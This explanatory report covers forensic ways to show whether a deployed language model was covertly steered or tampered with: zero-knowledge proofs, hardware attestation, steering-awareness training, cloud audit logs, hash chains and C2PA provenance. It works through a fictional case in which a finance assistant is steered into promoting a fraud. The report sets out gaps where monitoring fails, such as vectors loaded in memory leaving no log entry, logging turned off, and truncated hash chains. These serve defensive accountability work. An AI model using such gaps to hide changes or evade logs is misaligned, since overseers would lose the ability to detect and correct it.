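CommitLLM covers more of the serving system. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the software company LambdaClass designed it to reveal whether the operator used the declared weights, altered the choice of tokens or changed the reply afterwards. Checking the choice of tokens matters because fingerprints don't detect rules applied to output probabilities. Recording slows the server by 12% to 14%. An ordinary processor can check a 70-billion-weight Llama model in 1.3 milliseconds per token, so checking the savings reply would take about a quarter of a second. The published measurements are for models compressed to 8 bits.

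In all these schemes, the budgeting firm's software still makes the record. If an outsider holds the commitment, no one has to trust the firm's later conduct, but an intruder who controlled the server during the conversation might also have controlled the recording.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. A language model's operator could prove that weights with a particular hash, given a particular text and seed, produce a particular reply. The weights can stay secret, so this is one of the few methods that would let an outsider check a closed model.

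A proof of this kind would rule out undeclared steering. Adding a steering vector changes the computation, and the operator could prove that the declared computation produced the result only if the result would have been the same without the vector. But the declaration has to name the developer's published weights. Otherwise, an operator could fold a steering vector into a layer's bias and truthfully prove that the modified file produced the reply.

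The obstacle has been proving time. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model. If each token needs its own pass, as Karvonen and colleagues assume, proving the 200-token savings reply would take almost two days. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports proving about 86 tokens a minute for a Gemma 3 model and 174 for the much older GPT-2, with verification taking 1 to 3.7 seconds. At the Gemma speed, proving the savings reply would take less than two and a half minutes.

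That is fast enough to prove a few disputed replies but too slow to prove everything a busy service produces. A service producing a billion tokens a day generates about 694,000 a minute, roughly 8,000 times the speed of the Gemma prover. Gailly and colleagues reached 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work over several machines. Larger models would be slower to prove, and the Gemma 3 models vary widely in size.

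Proofs also depend on exact arithmetic, but GPUs round their results. *IMMACULATE* notes that zkLLM and similar systems avoid this problem by running the model with whole numbers only, which is inefficient on GPUs. Its method instead proves how far a normal run strays from an ideal version of the model, and only for a random sample of requests. This uses about 1% of the server's capacity.

As with random checks of logged sessions, this works best against a provider that cheats often. *IMMACULATE* assumes that a dishonest provider alters at least a tenth of its replies. At that rate, about 3,000 checks would give a 95% chance of exposing the provider, even if each check had only a 1% chance of detecting an altered reply. If an intruder altered five conversations in 10,000, a 95% chance would take about 600,000 checks. For a single incident, the firm would need to have kept enough information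 to prove how the disputed reply was computed.

An investigator doesn't have to trust the person who made a sound proof, but still has to trust the source of the published hash and needs separate evidence that the text in the proof matches what the customer sent and received.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can sign a statement about the software they are running. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and stores the hashes in a protected part of the chip. The chip signs them with a secret key, and a certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip. An investigator then compares the hashes with those of the approved software. The processor can also encrypt the running program's memory, so even the machine's owner can't easily read or change it.

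The signed statement covers what the machine measured, which is usually the software it loaded at startup. If the steering vector was part of that software package, the hash would change. If the server loaded the vector later, or received it with a request, the hash would stay the same unless the approved software measured and recorded it. The same applies to the model's weights, which servers often load separately.

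Even when a vector is supplied at run time, attestation can show what the approved software was able to do. If the published code has no function for changing activations and blocks add-ons, a matching hash is strong evidence against steering. If the code includes a steering plug-in like IBM's, the hash shows only that steering was possible, and the firm would also need the software to log every vector and its strength in a signed record.

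*IMMACULATE* cites an overhead of about 20% for protected execution on Nvidia's H100 GPUs, and notes that many other AI chips lack the feature. An intruder can also exploit a bug in the approved software to change its behaviour after the machine has measured it. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the protected hardware, and some attacks that exploit them need physical access to the machine, which the cloud company has in the savings case but the budgeting firm does not.

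Attestation therefore moves trust from the budgeting firm to the chip's manufacturer, its suppliers, the cloud company and whoever reviewed the approved software. That may be an improvement for an ordinary fraud investigation, because these companies have little reason to help the fraudsters, but rival governments might not accept it. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system for an international agreement in which neither side trusts the other's chips. Simple devices on the network cables record hashes of the traffic, and inspectors later re-run a random sample of the computations in a sealed facility. Cankaya also suggests recording projections or hashes of activations, because two slightly different computations can produce the same words.

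Cankaya points out that a hash mismatch in that design could come from cheating, a flipped bit in memory or a fault in the checking software. The two sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch. A court would face the same problem on a smaller scale if the budgeting firm blamed a failed check on a malfunction.

### Can a model report that someone is steering it?

A model processes its own activations, so it might be able to detect a change in them. *Steering Awareness* (November 2025) trained seven models and asked them whether someone had injected a concept and, if so, which one.

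The researchers made steering vectors for 500 concepts. For each, they took the model's activation for "Tell me about" the concept and subtracted the average for 152 neutral words such as "table" and "lamp". They added a vector at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Half of the detection examples contained a vector whose concept the model had to name. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. The rest contained random noise or no change. They mixed in an equal amount of ordinary instruction data to limit the damage to the model's other abilities, then tested the model on 121 new concepts.

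| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the models gave a false alarm in the main test. In a separate experiment that moved the vector to different tokens, Gemma 2 9B had false-alarm rates of 4% to 6%. At 5%, a firm with 10,000 unsteered conversations would get 500 false alarms.

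Gemma detected none of the vectors at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. It also detected vectors from other methods if they pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, but almost none of those that did not. The training had therefore taught it to recognise a family of vectors, so if the model reported no steering, that would be weak evidence that nobody had steered it.

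The training degraded some models. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, although the Qwen models lost less. With a weaker version of the training, Gemma scored 66.5%, with a detection rate of 77%. Without steering, the trained Qwen 32B model complied with 23% of harmful requests, compared with 1% for the original. Being able to report steering didn't help the models resist it, and vectors designed to produce wrong answers succeeded 39.6% of the time on the trained Gemma model, compared with 14.1% on the original.

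For the budgeting firm, this would work better as an alarm than as evidence. The tests asked the model directly about an injection, which a customer who wants savings advice wouldn't do, so the firm would have to ask separately while the same steering was active. The firm would also be relying on a report from the steered model, and an investigator would have to trust the firm to have kept that report.

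### Proving steering without identifying the vector

Even if the records establish that someone steered the assistant, the investigator may be unable to work out which vector they used, because different vectors can have the same effect. For example, suppose an activation has two entries and the output depends only on their sum. Adding either (3, 0) or (1, 2) raises the sum by 3, so nobody could tell from the output which vector the operator added.

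Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this. For weak steering, the model's scores for the possible next tokens change approximately in proportion to the vector:

$$o(v) \approx o_0 + \alpha J v$$

Here $o_0$ is the list of unsteered scores, $\alpha$ is the strength, and the grid of numbers $J$ describes how sensitive each score is to each entry of the activation. If some other vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, then

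$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. Any multiple of $v_0$ works too, which makes the number of equivalent vectors infinite.

The argument holds only approximately, and only if such a $v_0$ exists. $J$ also changes with the prompt, so a $v_0$ that has no effect on one question might affect another. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore tested two models on five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness. They added a random perpendicular vector to each steering vector and scored the replies. On average, the scores shifted by about an eighth of a standard deviation, which is usually considered negligible. But the added vectors had length 1, so the test is weak if the original vectors were much longer.

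They also compared vectors that two methods had produced for the same trait. In one case the vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, yet the replies received similar scores. That fits their argument, but it could also mean that neither vector had much effect on the trait.

These results concern what an observer can learn from outputs. Saved activations can reveal more. If the firm had kept the full activations at the steered layer, the investigator could subtract the re-run's activation from the saved one at the first steered token. The steering rule gives

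$$\tilde r - r = \lambda v$$

apart from rounding, which is the vector multiplied by its strength. A fingerprint holds too few numbers to recover the vector this way, but it can test a suspect. If the investigator found a vector file on the firm's server, they could re-run the conversation with that vector and see whether the fingerprint now matched.

The vector's purpose may be unclear even to someone who has a copy of it. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors to make models judge behaviour as "expected" rather than "taboo" or "normal". While they built the vectors, "expected" was always option C. When they reassigned the letters, the vectors mostly pushed the models towards the letter C, whatever it now meant. On another set of moral judgements, the vectors followed the meaning. An engineer could therefore be honestly mistaken about what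 a vector does.

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a vector meant to stop a model from agreeing with users' mistakes. It had a larger effect than any of 320 random directions that disturbed the model's other answers equally. They then built 320 more vectors from the original pairs of examples, but randomly swapped which side of each pair counted as good. Four of these had a larger effect than the real vector, so the real vector failed the strict test they had set in advance. This shows how hard it is to prove that the intended concept caused a change, but not that the vector worked for the wrong reason, because all four happened to point in nearly the same direction as the real one.

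An investigator can establish causation in the savings case without knowing what the vector represents. They can run the customer's question many times with and without the vector and compare how often the assistant recommends the scheme. If the recommendation appears in half the runs with the vector and none without it, the vector can cause the recommendation, and a matching fingerprint would tie that vector to this conversation. Neither result would show whether the person who installed the vector wanted to promote a fraud or only to make the assistant sound more enthusiastic.

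## Cloud audit records of who changed the serving system

A fingerprint could show that somebody steered the budgeting assistant, and a vector file on the server might match it, but neither would identify who installed the file. To find that person, investigators would check audit logs, which record what people and programs did to a computer system. The budgeting firm rents its servers, so its cloud company already keeps some of these logs.

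### Administration and use

Cloud companies separate records of changes to a system from records of its use. Changes include starting a machine, deploying a model or giving a colleague new permissions, while use includes each request to a model. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls these management events and data events. Google Cloud's nearest equivalents are Admin Activity and Data Access logs, although Google also counts reading a configuration as data access.

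Cloud companies usually log administrative actions for free and let customers decide whether to log use, mainly because use generates far more records. A firm might deploy a model once a month but send it a million requests a day.

In the savings case, an investigator would need records of both administration and use. An administration record might show that an engineer deployed a new version of the assistant on Tuesday morning, but only a record of use could show that the customer's question arrived that afternoon.

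### What AWS and Google Cloud log by default

AWS's audit service, CloudTrail, is on as soon as a customer opens an account. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes an unalterable record of the past 90 days of management events. To keep events longer, the customer has to set up a "trail", which copies them into the customer's own storage.

Bedrock is AWS's service for running models from Anthropic and other developers. CloudTrail logs most Bedrock requests by default because AWS classes them as management events, even though they use the service rather than manage it. The sample entry in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* contains the user's name, access key ID, network address, the time and the model's name, but no prompt or reply. Searches of a Bedrock document collection are data events, which CloudTrail does not log by default. If the assistant had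 retrieved a planted page from such a collection, the default log would not record the search.

The defaults also depend on which web address the firm's software uses. Bedrock has a second address for requests, bedrock-mantle. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* classifies requests sent there as data events, which are off by default and cost extra to log. A firm that moved its assistant to bedrock-mantle could lose its record of requests without noticing.

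Prompts and replies go into a separate log that is also off by default. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, this log does not cover bedrock-mantle. On the original address, it captures the whole request that the firm's software sent. That would include any hidden instruction or retrieved passages the software had added, which the budgeting firm's own log lacks. None of the fields concerns activations. AWS fills in every field except some optional tags from the caller, so an investigator should give those tags less weight.

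The identity in an AWS entry would usually be that of the firm's server, because the firm's software sends the requests for its customers. The firm would still have to keep its own record of which customer was behind each request.

Google's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* states that customers cannot disable Admin Activity logs, which record administrative actions and are kept for a fixed 400 days. Data Access logs are off by default, except for BigQuery, Google's database service. Google Cloud keeps them for 30 days unless the customer chooses another period, from one day to ten years.

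Google also splits the record of a single request between two logs. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* shows that the audit log contains the caller's identity and network address but no prompt, while the request-response log contains the prompt and reply but neither the caller nor the address. An investigator therefore needs both logs to connect a caller to what the model wrote. Even with both, the caller's identity may be vague, because Google attributes every request made with a standard API key to the one software account behind that key.

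The request-response log can also cover only a sample of requests. If a firm logs a tenth of its requests to save money, there is a one-in-ten chance that the log includes the disputed reply. Google Cloud notes that the model version field for Gemini models often contains only the word "default", which is little help in establishing whether the model changed.

| Record | On by default? | Prompts and replies? | How long it lasts |
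|---|---|---|---|
| AWS event history | Yes | No | 90 days |
| AWS data events | No | No | As long as the customer stores them |
| AWS prompt and reply log | No | Yes | Until someone deletes the logging configuration |
| Google Admin Activity | Yes, always | No | 400 days |
| Google Data Access | No, except BigQuery | No | 30 days unless changed |
| Google request-response log | No | Yes, for all or a sample of requests | As long as the customer stores it |

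A savings fraud can go unnoticed for longer than these periods. The customer had told the assistant she would not need the money for two years. If she discovered the fraud only when she tried to withdraw her savings after those two years, every record with a default time limit would have expired.

### Changes that the cloud logs miss

A customer's audit trail covers actions in the customer's own cloud account. If the budgeting firm had used a closed model through Bedrock and the model's developer had retrained or steered it, the change would have happened outside the firm's account, and the firm's trail would not have recorded it. The firm's log might contain the same model name before and after the change.

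How the cloud company runs the model can still narrow down the suspects. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS runs each developer's models in separate accounts that the developer cannot enter. An engineer at the developer could therefore supply an altered version but could not steer the copy running on AWS. AWS's own staff might be able to steer it, and the customer would have no record of it.

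Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency* describes log entries that give the time, action and reason whenever Google staff access a customer's data. These entries could expose a Google employee who opened the budgeting firm's files. They would probably not record a change to one of Google's own models, since that change does not require access to customer data.

Rented servers leave a different gap, because the firm controls the serving software and the cloud company sees little of what happens inside the machine. Suppose an engineer at the budgeting firm starts a server, copies a vector file to it from cloud storage and loads the vector into the running model. The cloud company logs the server's start by default. It can also log the file being read from storage, but AWS classes this as a data event, so the firm would have had to turn that logging on. Loading the vector happens in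 the server's memory and involves no request to the cloud company, so the audit log doesn't record it. If the engineer had computed the vector on the server, there would be no file transfer to log either.

IBM's steering plug-in widens the gap in cloud audit records because a single request can override the configured vector and strength, and that request goes to the firm's server rather than to the cloud company.

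Using a managed platform for open models doesn't fill the gap either. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* lists the operations that Google audits on its AI platform, including uploading a model, deploying it and starting a tuning job. The list doesn't include changes to a running model's activations.

The server's operating system can keep its own log of logins and commands, which might show the engineer loading the vector. But the firm has to configure it, and anyone with full administrator rights on the server can usually edit the log unless the server immediately sends copies elsewhere.

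### How a hash chain exposes changes

An audit log is weak evidence against people who could have rewritten it. Hash chains address this by making each record's hash depend on all earlier records.

1. The logging program combines the first record with a fixed starting value and hashes the result.
2. It hashes each later record together with the previous record's hash.
3. At regular intervals it signs the latest hash with a secret key.
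4. It sends a copy of the signed hash to someone whom the people in the log do not control.

In symbols, if $m_i$ is record number $i$ and $H$ is the hash function,

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, m_i)$$

A toy version can be checked by hand. Suppose each record's text corresponds to a number and the hash starts at 0. Each new hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the record's number and dividing by 997. Priya and Tom are engineers at the budgeting firm.

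| Record | Number | Before dividing by 997 | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02, Priya starts the server | 412 | 31 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| 09:40, Tom loads a steering vector | 275 | 31 × 412 + 275 = 13,047 | 86 |
| 10:15, Tom removes the vector | 638 | 31 × 86 + 638 = 3,304 | 313 |

Now suppose Tom rewrites the second record to read "Tom restarts the program", which corresponds to 290. Its hash should now be 101 instead of 86. If he leaves the old hashes in place, anyone who recalculates them will find the mismatch. If he recalculates all the hashes, the file will be consistent again, but the final hash will be 778. An outsider who had kept the original final hash, 313, would know that someone had changed the log. Deleting the second record would also fail, because the final hash would become 449.

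Deleting only the last record is harder to detect. The remaining two records form a valid chain that ends in 86, and only the outside copy of the later hash shows that there was a third.

With the toy rule, Tom could easily find a second record with the same hash, since 1,272 has the same effect as 275. Real systems use a much stronger function, such as SHA-256.

AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes an optional feature that hashes every log file and, once an hour, produces a "digest" listing that hour's hashes. AWS signs each digest with a key that the customer does not hold, and each digest includes the previous one's signature. The checking program starts from the newest digest and works backwards through the chain. If there was no activity in an hour, CloudTrail still produces an empty digest, so an investigator can tell a quiet hour from a missing file.

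An administrator can still interrupt the chain by turning the feature off. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, CloudTrail creates no digests for log files it delivers while the feature is off. The first digest after it resumes has blank fields where the link to the previous digest should be. An investigator would see the break but could not use the chain to check the logs from that period. By default, the digests go into the same storage as the logs, so someone with enough access could delete both, though they could not forge replacements.

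A copy held by another organisation gives better protection. For some of Anthropic's advanced models, Google can send prompts and replies to Anthropic in real time and in tamper-proof form, so that Anthropic's safety staff can look for abuse. If the budgeting firm had used one of these models, its staff could not have rewritten Anthropic's copy. Bedrock has a similar setting for sharing data with developers, and AWS requires it for access to certain models.

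If Tom had written "routine restart" at 09:40 in the first place, the chain would protect that false entry as well as an accurate one. If he had loaded the vector in a way that created no record, the log would contain two genuine entries and pass every check. An empty CloudTrail digest shows only that CloudTrail delivered no log files in that hour. Somebody could still have been steering the model throughout.

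### A proposed audit trail for language models

Cloud logs also leave out the reasons for a change and whether anyone approved it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording technical events and human decisions in one hash-chained log. In one example, similar to the savings case, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and months later the bank has to find out which model version, instructions and settings were live and who had authorised them. The paper notes that this information is often scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails.

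The log would start with the choice of a base model and continue through training, testing, deployment and use. During fine-tuning, it would record the data, the settings and the test results. After deployment, an event named ServingConfigChanged would record changes to prompt templates, sampling, retrieval and similar settings. Other events would record each request, each time a safety filter intervened, and the opening and closing of incidents.

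Human decisions would have three event types. An Approval records permission, such as to use a dataset or release a model. A RiskWaiver records an exception to the normal rules, with a time limit or other conditions. An Attestation records a person's formal statement, for instance that a dataset's licence allows its use, and is unrelated to hardware attestation. Each record identifies who made the decision, why, and which models or deployments it covers. An industry could add its own rules to the format, such as requiring an Approval before every deployment.

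Ojewale and colleagues also suggest a way to link records across companies that will not share their logs. A company could publish a signed reference to a log entry, with a few harmless details such as the hash of a model file. A developer could use this to tell customers that it had changed a closed model, without revealing what it changed. Customers would then have a date to investigate, but only if the developer chose to publish the reference.

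The researchers built a small Python prototype. A few lines added to a training script record fine-tuning events, and a component in front of the model records hashes of each request and reply. Staff enter approvals through a command-line tool. A checking function recalculates the chain and reports the first record that does not fit. The researchers call the overhead modest but give no measurements, and they apply the design to the mortgage case only as a thought experiment.

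The prototype's chain is unsigned, so someone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate every hash, as Tom did. Ojewale and colleagues recommend signatures for stronger versions. A log with its last records missing still passes when the chain is replayed, even if every remaining record has a valid signature, unless someone has kept the hash of a missing record elsewhere. Their claim that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log is therefore too strong.

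The design does not mention steering or activations, but it could cover them. It calls for a record of any setting that "materially shapes behavior", and each event has a free-form field where an engineer could describe a vector. However, the researchers say they do not aim to preserve "every low-level knob", and an engineer might reasonably count steering strength as one. In the prototype, a ServingConfigChanged event exists only if a script calls the logger. Loading a vector by another route creates no event, and a single request that overrides the usual settings doesn't create one either.

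### The missing configuration record

To cover steering, the log needs a configuration record for each vector. The table uses Tom's vector as an example.

| Field | Example | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Vector hash | Hash of the file "friendly-tone" | Identifies the exact file |
| Layer | Layer 30 | The same vector can have different effects at different layers |
| Strength | 4 | Determines how far the vector moves the activations |
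| Scope | All tokens, but only in questions about savings | Shows whether the vector affected this customer's reply |
| Start and end | 09:40 to 10:15 on 3 March | Shows whether the vector was live during the conversation |
| Author | Tom, from his own login | Gives investigators someone to question |
| Approver | Priya, with her test results | Shows who else knew about the change, and what they checked |

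The firm has to keep the vector file as well as its hash, since nobody can reconstruct the vector from the hash. Vector files are so small that storing them costs little.

A matching hash identifies the file, but a different hash does not mean the steering was different. The steering rule adds $\lambda v$ to the activations, and

$$\lambda v = \frac{\lambda}{2} \times 2v$$

so doubling every number in the vector and halving the strength has the same effect, apart from rounding. The new file would nevertheless have a new hash. An investigator who finds an unfamiliar file therefore has to compare the numbers, or run the model with each version, before concluding that Tom used something else.

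Each entry in the prompt and output log should contain the identifier of the configuration that produced the reply. Otherwise the investigator has to match log entries to audit records by time, which can fail when several servers run different configurations at once. If a request overrides the settings, the log should include the values the model used. Unsteered replies need an identifier too, because a blank field could mean that there was no steering or that nobody recorded it.

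The serving software should write the record when it applies the vector, so the firm does not have to rely on engineers to report their own changes. An intruder could still modify the software to skip this step, but attestation can make that harder.

An investigator can check a steering record, unlike most audit entries, against evidence outside the log. If the firm saved activation fingerprints, a re-run with the declared vector, layer and strength should match them, and a clear mismatch would mean that the record is wrong or incomplete. The test would expose Tom if he had declared a harmless vector for a friendly tone but loaded a different one, provided the difference was large enough to detect. It would not reveal a false name in the author field.

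### Separating duties

Many audit systems protect poorly against insiders, because the administrator who can change the model can often change the logging too.

The usual safeguard is separation of duties, which divides a task so that no one person can both make a change and hide it. At the budgeting firm, Tom could propose a vector but would need Priya's approval before the server accepted it. The server could add records to the log but not edit or delete them. A third person with no access to the model would control the log's storage and the permission to turn logging off.

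Security staff already treat switching off AI logs as a warning sign. The detection.fyi rule *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* rates it as high severity and recommends that firms let only a few administrators change the logging settings and set up alerts for any change. CloudTrail records changes to the prompt log's settings by default because they are management events. An insider who turned off the prompt log would therefore leave an entry in the 90-day event history, and changing or deleting the firm's own trail would not remove it.

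An approver can miss a harmful change when the change is a vector. Priya cannot tell what a vector will do by looking at its thousands of numbers, so she would have to compare the assistant's replies with and without it. If the vector changed only replies to questions about savings and she tested it on questions about rent, she could approve in good faith the change that led to the fraud.

Urgent repairs also make the rule harder to follow, since a firm with a broken assistant may not want to wait for a second signature. With Ojewale and colleagues' RiskWaiver, Tom could make the change alone, but the record would contain his reason and an expiry time, and Priya could review it the next day.

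A firm with one engineer cannot divide the work internally, but it can send its hashes, or the records themselves, to an outside auditor or another company as it creates them. The engineer could still steer the model and write a false entry about it, but could not replace that entry after the customer complained.

Requiring two people also makes a stolen login less useful. An intruder with only Tom's password could propose a vector but not put it into service through the normal process. If investigators found the vector running without Priya's approval, they would know that someone had bypassed the process, but Tom would still be a suspect.

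## What content provenance and watermarks can add

Provenance data is signed information about how someone made a file, and a watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. Both come with the reply, so the customer in the savings case might already have a copy, whereas she would have to ask the budgeting firm or its cloud company for the audit logs. Either could help show that the firm's system wrote the recommendation, which would matter if the firm's log contained a different reply. Neither normally includes information about the model's activations.

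### How C2PA signs a file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for provenance data. Camera makers, Adobe and AI image generators use it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The standard's signed record is called a provenance manifest or Content Credential.

In version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA (2026) builds a manifest from assertions, a claim and a signature. An assertion is a single statement about the file, such as which program created it. The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each, and the signer signs the claim. Version 2.4 keeps this structure. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) gives the example of a picture from an invented image generator, Fabrikam Text2Image 3.5. Signing it would work like this:

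1. The generator makes the picture and writes an assertion with the action ("created"), the time (14:30 UTC on 15 March 2026), its own name and version, and a standard code for content that comes entirely from a trained model.
2. It hashes the picture file and puts the hash in a second assertion. The hash leaves out the bytes that hold the manifest, because adding the manifest changes the file.
3. It hashes both assertions and lists the hashes in the claim.
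4. It signs the claim with Fabrikam's secret key. An outside time-stamping service can also sign the time.
5. It embeds the manifest in the picture file.

If someone changes a pixel, the file no longer matches the hash in the second assertion. If they change the date, the first assertion no longer matches the claim. If they also change the claim to match, the signature fails. They could delete the manifest and sign a new one, but they would have to use their own key instead of Fabrikam's. The program that verifies the file also checks the signer's certificate against a trust list of the authorities whose certificates C2PA accepts.

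The manifest can also hold the prompt, any reference images and settings such as the random seed. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal data, and anyone who receives the file can read them.

### Signing plain text

An image file has room for a manifest, but a plain text reply consists only of characters. Version 2.3 therefore lets software write the manifest in invisible characters at the end of the text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally choose between forms of the preceding character. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can represent one byte of the manifest. To check the text, a program removes the selectors, converts the rest to a standard form and compares its hash with the one in the manifest.

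These characters survive copying and pasting, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. One example in the specification sets aside 4,213 bytes for a manifest. In plain text that would take 4,213 invisible characters, perhaps four times as many as the visible ones in the savings reply. But if the customer copied only the sentence about the scheme, her copy would not include the manifest.

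Constable and Hadley (2026) told Unicode's technical committee in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that the method breaks the standard's rules for variation selectors, although they thought it unlikely to disrupt text search or display. The C2PA specification treats the method as a last resort, as the documentation for the software library *c2pa_unstructured_text* points out. C2PA has separate methods for source code and web pages. A web page can contain the manifest or a link to it, but a chat page changes with every message, so the firm would have to sign it again each time.

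Suppose the firm had signed each reply and the customer had pasted the full reply she received into an email. She would then have the firm's signature on the fraudulent recommendation. The firm could not plausibly claim she had invented it, and if its log showed a harmless reply to the same question, investigators would have good reason to think someone had rewritten the log. A screenshot would not preserve the signature.

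### What a valid manifest proves

A valid manifest proves that the holder of a particular key signed certain statements about a file, and that nobody has since changed the parts of the file that the hash covers. C2PA's specification limits the check to whether the assertions belong to the file and are "correctly formed, and free from tampering". A company could sign a statement that a picture came from a camera when a model had generated it, and the manifest would still be valid. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) therefore overstates what the signature proves when it describes it as assurance that the signed information is accurate.

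The hash can also exclude bytes outside the manifest. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises C2PA for not detecting changes to these bytes. The specification allows them to contain ordinary metadata and gives an unverified user name as an example. An investigator who found a name there should give it very little weight, because anyone could have changed it without invalidating the signature.

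Manifests are not designed to identify the user. In version 2.0 of its specification, released in January 2024, C2PA removed the fields for identifying people, and the official trust list covers certificates for hardware and software. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that such standards aim to show that content is authentic, not to trace misuse afterwards. It suggests that AI services could keep records linking each output to an account, but this would not help when someone runs an open model at home. The budgeting firm already logs accounts, so it could add the hash of each signed reply to the log entry. Investigators could then match the customer's copy to her account, though they would still be uncertain who was using it.

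Steering a model's activations would not make an ordinary manifest invalid. The program's name, its version and the code for AI-generated content would all still be correct.

### A custom assertion for steering

Version 2.4 has an assertion for describing the AI model. The schema that Google (2026) published for this assertion requires only the model type. The model's name and an identifier, such as a web address, are optional, and there is no dedicated field for a hash of the weights or for steering.

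The closest existing place for steering settings is the manifest's section for generation settings. C2PA's example contains a seed, a guidance scale of 7.5, 50 processing steps and the name of a scheduling program. An operator could add a steering strength there, but there is no standard name for it that other companies' software could search for.

C2PA also lets organisations define their own assertions, with labels that begin with the organisation's internet domain. Camargo proposes a "deployment manifest" containing hashes of the weights, the hidden instruction, the retrieval set-up, the activation changes, the output-probability rules and the sampling settings. The budgeting firm could put similar information in a custom assertion and add the identifier of its configuration record:

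```json
"com.example.serving-config": {
  "configurationId": "0303-0940",
  "weightsHash": "sha256:41c7...",
  "hiddenInstructionHash": "sha256:d09e...",
  "retrievalConfigHash": "sha256:b53a...",
  "steering": [
    { "vectorHash": "sha256:7ab2...", "layer": 30, "strength": 4 }
  ],
  "probabilityRules": [],
  "sampling": { "temperature": 0.7, "seed": 58213 }
}
```

The empty list is a signed statement that the firm applied no output-probability rules. The hashes keep the firm's instruction and vectors private.

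C2PA distinguishes assertions that the signer creates from those it gathers from elsewhere, and by default it attributes the created ones to the signer. The firm should create this assertion itself, because otherwise it could later blame another source for the contents. An assertion can also carry a label indicating that its data came from protected hardware, but the label is only another statement by the signer, so an investigator would still want the hardware's own attestation.

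Someone who reuses a signed file in a new one can remove a custom assertion. The new claim must record the removal and the assertion's label, so an investigator would at least learn that serving information had been removed.

If Tom, the engineer in the earlier example, loaded a vector and the signing software didn't record it, the firm would sign an incomplete list, though it could not change that list later.

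### A camera that signed the wrong pictures

In late August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Within about nine days, the company had confirmed a flaw. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* describes how a photographer, Adam Horshack, copied an image from a camera without C2PA onto the Z6 III's memory card and used the multiple-exposure function to combine it with a black frame. The Z6 III signed the result as its own photograph, even though Horshack had not broken the encryption or stolen a key.

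Nikon suspended the service and revoked the signatures issued before the suspension, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports. The revocation also applied to signatures on genuine photographs. Revocation works only if the program that checks a file looks for it. Some other checking sites still accepted the falsified images, according to heise's *Photo news*, and PetaPixel concluded that a full solution would require changes to the checking tools.

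Someone inside the budgeting firm could do much the same thing. If the signing software signed any text the server sent it, an intruder could submit a reply the model never wrote and get a genuine signature on it.

Quinn (2025), in a presentation for the news-media standards body IPTC, said that C2PA would freeze its interim trust list on 1 January 2026 and encourage companies to move to the official one. Files signed under an interim certificate while it was valid still pass a check against the interim list. Two programs that use different lists could give different results for the same file, so an investigator should record which list each program used.

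### Why a missing manifest proves little

A manifest can disappear even when no one is trying to hide anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that screenshots, re-encoding and "most upload paths" remove it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) reports only that "some" social media sites remove metadata when users upload files. Neither gives a measured rate of removal.

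Other figures show how rare manifests are, but not how often platforms remove them. In mid-2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) that its software had collected from the web. Some of the other images may have lost a manifest, while others probably never had one. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* describes a March 2026 study by Indicator, in which Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI as AI-generated but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Those images used another type of metadata, and a platform can keep metadata without displaying a label.

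*From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that people would be deterred from removing provenance data only if checkers treated its absence as suspicious. About one image in 450 has a manifest, so that rule would make almost every image suspect. The rule might work within a single service. If the budgeting firm signed every reply, an unsigned copy would deserve a closer look, although the customer might have taken a screenshot or copied part of the text.

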